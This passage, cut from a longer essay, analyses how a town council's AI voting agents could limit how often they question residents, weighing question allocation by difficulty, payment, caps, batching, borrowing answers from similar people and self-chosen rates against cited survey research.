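√(wA/c),

where w is the importance of the question and c is the cost of an answer.

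As with the digital twins, a model can come close to most people's answers without capturing how they differ, so its predictions can be accurate and still hard to correct. In one dataset, questions that tested whether an irrelevant number sways people's estimates ranked fourth of 14 tasks for accuracy but were among the five hardest to correct.

Suppose 80 of the town's decisions are routine, with a difficulty of 1, and 20 are contentious, with a difficulty of 4. Under the rule, the council asks 142 residents about each contentious decision and 71 about each routine one. If it chooses them at random, each resident can expect 8.5 questions a year. The variances for the 100 decisions add up to 1.69, which is 10% less than the 1.88 they would total if the council asked 85 residents about every decision.

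Ye and Yoganarasimhan found gains of about this size in simulations based on real answers. Compared with collecting the same number of answers to every question and not using the model, their method reduced the mean squared error by 11.4% on 68 questions from behavioural economics and by 10.5% on 133 questions from a 2024 American election survey. Most of the improvement came from collecting more answers to some questions and fewer to others. Using the model's predictions while keeping the numbers equal reduced the error by only 3.6% and 1.5%.

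In the election survey, the method collected between 22 and 80 answers per question, compared with about 38 each under an equal split. Voter registration was easy to predict. On the presidential vote and several questions about Gaza, the model predicted nearly the same answer for everyone, so its predictions didn't help estimate the average.

The method learns to estimate a new question's difficulty from its wording, which requires an archive of past questions with both human and predicted answers. A council without an archive could run a pilot, but a small pilot can make the final results less accurate. When Ye and Yoganarasimhan used a third of a 2,000-answer budget on a pilot with ten answers per question, the final error was 4.6% higher than with the conventional design.

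This remedy removes the inequality in the number of questions and gives neither group extra influence. It suits only estimates of the town's opinion, because it gives group B's members no extra chance to correct their own votes. Even then, the estimate can miss group B's views. If the model predicts group A well on a question and group B badly, the question looks easy to predict overall, and the council will ask few people about it.

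### Paying for answers

Payment compensates people for the load without reducing it. *Applications of the experience sampling method (ESM) in paediatric healthcare* reports that some diary studies paid between $0.25 and $2.50 for each completed questionnaire. At $2.50 an answer, the town would pay each member of group A $12.50 a year and each member of group B $100, for a yearly total of $21,250. If an answer takes ten minutes, the rate is $15 an hour.

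Money also seems to keep people answering. Howard and Lamb report that in Wrzus and Neubauer's meta-analysis, people completed 82.2% of questionnaires in studies that paid them, 77.5% in studies with other rewards and 76.2% in studies with none. The gap was much wider in a project that followed three groups of students for 35 to 62 days. Students who received only course credit completed 32.8%, compared with 76.7% for money and 71.4% for a prize. A voting agent's questions have no end date, so the longer project is the closer comparison, although its groups may have differed in other ways.

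The evidence on how to pay people for answering is mixed. According to *Adherence to ecological momentary assessment studies in children and adolescents with psychopathology*, young people completed more of their questionnaires in studies with structured incentives than in those with flat fees, gifts or no payment. But when Businelle and colleagues randomly assigned adults to earn either $1 per questionnaire or an amount based on the percentage they completed, the two groups completed almost the same share, 83.9% and 83.0%.

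A council could also pay more for questions that take longer. *Implementing real-time assessments of substance use cravings, triggers, and mood* describes a study that paid people involved with the justice system more for an evening survey with ten extra items. They completed 92.8% of the evening surveys, a slightly higher rate than for the shorter surveys earlier in the day. Everyone was offered the extra money for the longer survey, so the study can't show how much the payment helped.

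Singer and Kulka (2002), in *Paying Respondents for Survey Participation*, consider payment particularly useful with people on low incomes, who are harder to find and may have little motivation to take part. Singer and Couper (2008) cite several studies in which payment affected some groups more than others, but note that this doesn't always happen. If it happened in the town, a fee might reduce dropout among the people whom digital twins predict less well.

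Singer et al. (1998) describe two worries among survey researchers about paying people to answer. One is that people may think it unfair if those who first refused get more money than those who agreed at once. The town could avoid this by paying everyone the same fee per answer. The other worry, which may be more serious for public decisions, is that payment may replace the wish to help and so make answers less careful. Most national surveys don't pay, according to a World Bank blog post, whose author suspects this is partly because people regard answering truthfully as a civic duty.

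A fee per answer also rewards someone who taps without reading. Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, study this problem among workers who check an AI system's suggested answers. Suppose the system is wrong with probability p, and a worker who makes effort e catches a mistake with probability e. The effort costs her the equivalent of e²/2 in pay. If she earns R for each correct answer, her effort adds Rpe to her expected pay, so she does best by choosing e = Rp. An effort of 0.8 then requires a reward of 8 when the system is wrong 10% of the time, but 80 when it is wrong 1% of the time. Yin and colleagues prove that every payment rule based only on accuracy becomes unaffordable in this way as the system improves.

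Their solution is to show a deliberately wrong suggestion in a known share s of the tasks and pay the worker a bonus b for catching it. She then chooses effort e = sb, however accurate the system is. If s is 10% and b is 8, her effort is 0.8.

A resident who sees her agent's prediction is also tempted to accept it, but the council can't use this solution to check her preferences, because only she knows the right answer. The council could test whether she had read the facts in the briefing. Paying residents for matching their earlier answers would penalise those who are undecided or have changed their minds, many of them in group B. Yin and colleagues tested their scheme only on simulated workers who all respond to money in the same way.

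### Caps and batches

A cap on questions relieves the burden most directly, but its drawbacks depend on what the agent does once its owner reaches the cap. If the cap lets a member of group B answer only 20 of her 40 questions and the agent guesses the other 20, it gets about 8 wrong, as it would if she had ignored them.

The agent could abstain instead, which would avoid votes against her wishes but also lose the 12 it would have cast correctly. On average, guessing leaves her side four votes better off than abstaining. Abstaining is better for her side if the guesses are right less than half the time, which can happen when a resident's party is a poor guide to her views.

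It also matters which 20 questions she gets. If the agent asks about doubtful decisions as they arise, she will reach the cap around midsummer and have no say for the rest of the year. Suppose its confidence on the 40 doubtful decisions is spread evenly between 50% and 70%. If it asked her about the 20 it was least sure of, it would guess the rest with an average confidence of 65% and get 7 wrong instead of 8. The gain would be larger if some decisions mattered much more than others. But the agent can't know in January what will come up in October, so it would have to hold some questions back.

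The council could cap the interruptions but let her answer more questions if she wanted to. After the twentieth question, the agent would stop sending notifications and put doubtful decisions on a list, with its guess beside each one. She could correct the guesses she cared about when she had time. This preserves more of what she is owed under the second view, although someone who never opens the list is no better off than under an ordinary cap.

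Batching reduces interruptions without leaving any decisions to the agent. If each interruption takes a minute and each answer takes ten, asking 40 questions separately takes 440 minutes a year, and asking them in 12 monthly batches takes 412. That saves only 6%, though the saving grows if several questions share one briefing. Batching also delays answers, and a decision due next week can't wait for the monthly batch.

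I found only indirect evidence on whether people prefer batches. Businelle and colleagues found no interaction between the number of prompts and questionnaire length, so sending longer questionnaires less often made no clear difference to completion. Completion was also no better when prompts came at fixed times than at random ones. But their longest questionnaires had only 25 short items, while a batch of three or four planning decisions could take more than half an hour.

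### Borrowing answers from similar people

When group B's members share opinions that the model misses, an answer from one of them can improve the guesses for the others. *Whom to Query for What* (Ding, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that works this way. A language model picks the question likely to reveal the most about the group. A graph neural network links people to their demographic traits and past answers, and sorts them into clusters based on those links. The system asks the person at the centre of each cluster and infers everyone else's answers.

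On an American election survey, this method asked 10% of the people in each round and predicted answers to new questions better than the best alternative tested, by 17.1% after one round and 12.6% after four. Having a language model fill in each person's missing answers separately didn't reliably help, so the links between people were important.

The method worked much worse for some people. Ding and colleagues ranked respondents by how much the predictions would improve if the system had their real answers. The table shows how often the system predicted answers correctly after four rounds in one set of trials.

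| Share of people asked in each round | Everyone | Hardest 10% | Hardest 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 48.8% | 35.6% | 32.2% |
| 30% | 50.0% | 44.1% | 43.2% |
| 50% | 50.7% | 54.5% | 56.1% |

Asking five times as many people hardly changed overall accuracy but raised it by 24 percentage points for the 5% who were hardest to predict. This supports the view that hard-to-predict people are owed questions of their own. Part of the pattern arises because the ranking selected the people who had the most to gain from being asked.

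Borrowing also risks stereotyping. A wheelchair user's agent might oppose a new cycle lane because other disabled residents did, even though she rides a handcycle. The system that Ding and colleagues built adds its inferred answers to each person's record and uses them in later rounds, so one wrong assumption can lead to others. An agent could label borrowed answers, show them to her and delete any she rejects, but checking them would give her more work.

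The residents at the centre of each cluster might get more questions than before. They would be answering for people like them, much as universities expect minority academics to represent their group on committees. A grey sheep would rarely be at the centre of a cluster, so would seldom be asked. Ding and colleagues believe their method directs questions to the people who are hardest to predict, because predictions about them improved most, but the improvement could also come from other people's answers.

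### Letting people set their own rate

Each resident could tell her agent how sure it must be before it votes without asking. This solves a problem in the original rule, which used one value of c for everybody. Someone who finds questions tiresome could let her agent guess more often, and a resident of group A who felt left out could ask for more questions.

Letting people choose how many questions they get could make participation as unequal as it is on open platforms. Suppose 20 members of group B keep getting 40 questions a year and the other 80 choose 5. The group's total falls from 4,000 to 1,200. Each of the 80 saves nearly six hours a year, but their agent guesses 35 more of their votes and gets about 14 of those wrong. If those 80 chose fewer questions because they work long hours or care for relatives, the town would represent people with little free time less accurately than people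 with more.

The agent could help people choose by showing what each setting would mean, such as "20 questions a year and about 8 wrong votes". The estimate of wrong votes would be too low for anyone the model is confidently wrong about. The default would also matter, because many people would probably never change it.

If the council uses the answers to estimate the town's opinion, it has to weight them to account for how often each resident chose to be asked. Weighting can't represent residents who chose never to be asked, so the council could ask everyone to accept one or two extra questions a year, chosen at random.

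### What each remedy does to the load

In the table, group B starts with 40 questions per member each year. Inverse-probability weighting is included for comparison.

| Remedy | Effect on group B's load | View it mainly answers | Main price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-and-half mix | Reduces it to about 24 | Burden and extra influence | More guessed votes |
| Allocation by question | Reduces it to 8.5 | Burden and extra influence | No help with individual votes |
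| Cap of 20 | Reduces it to 20 | Burden | About 8 wrong votes each |
| Borrowed answers | Reduces it for most people | Burden | Stereotyping and more work for typical members |
| Self-chosen rate | Depends on each person | Burden and what people are owed | Unequal participation |
| Batching | Leaves it at 40, with fewer interruptions | Burden | Delay |
| Payment | Leaves it at 40 and compensates for it | Burden | $100 each at $2.50 an answer |
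| Weighting | Leaves it at 40 and corrects only the count | Extra influence | No relief from the work |

Support like that offered by assemblies, such as translation, would make each question easier to answer without changing the number of questions. The council could also combine remedies. With the half-and-half mix, a fee of $2.50 and correct weights, a member of group B would answer about 24 questions a year, receive about $61 and have no more than an equal influence on the town's estimate. If her agent also voted for her, it would still get about seven of its doubtful guesses wrong each year, and neither the fee nor the weights would correct those votes.
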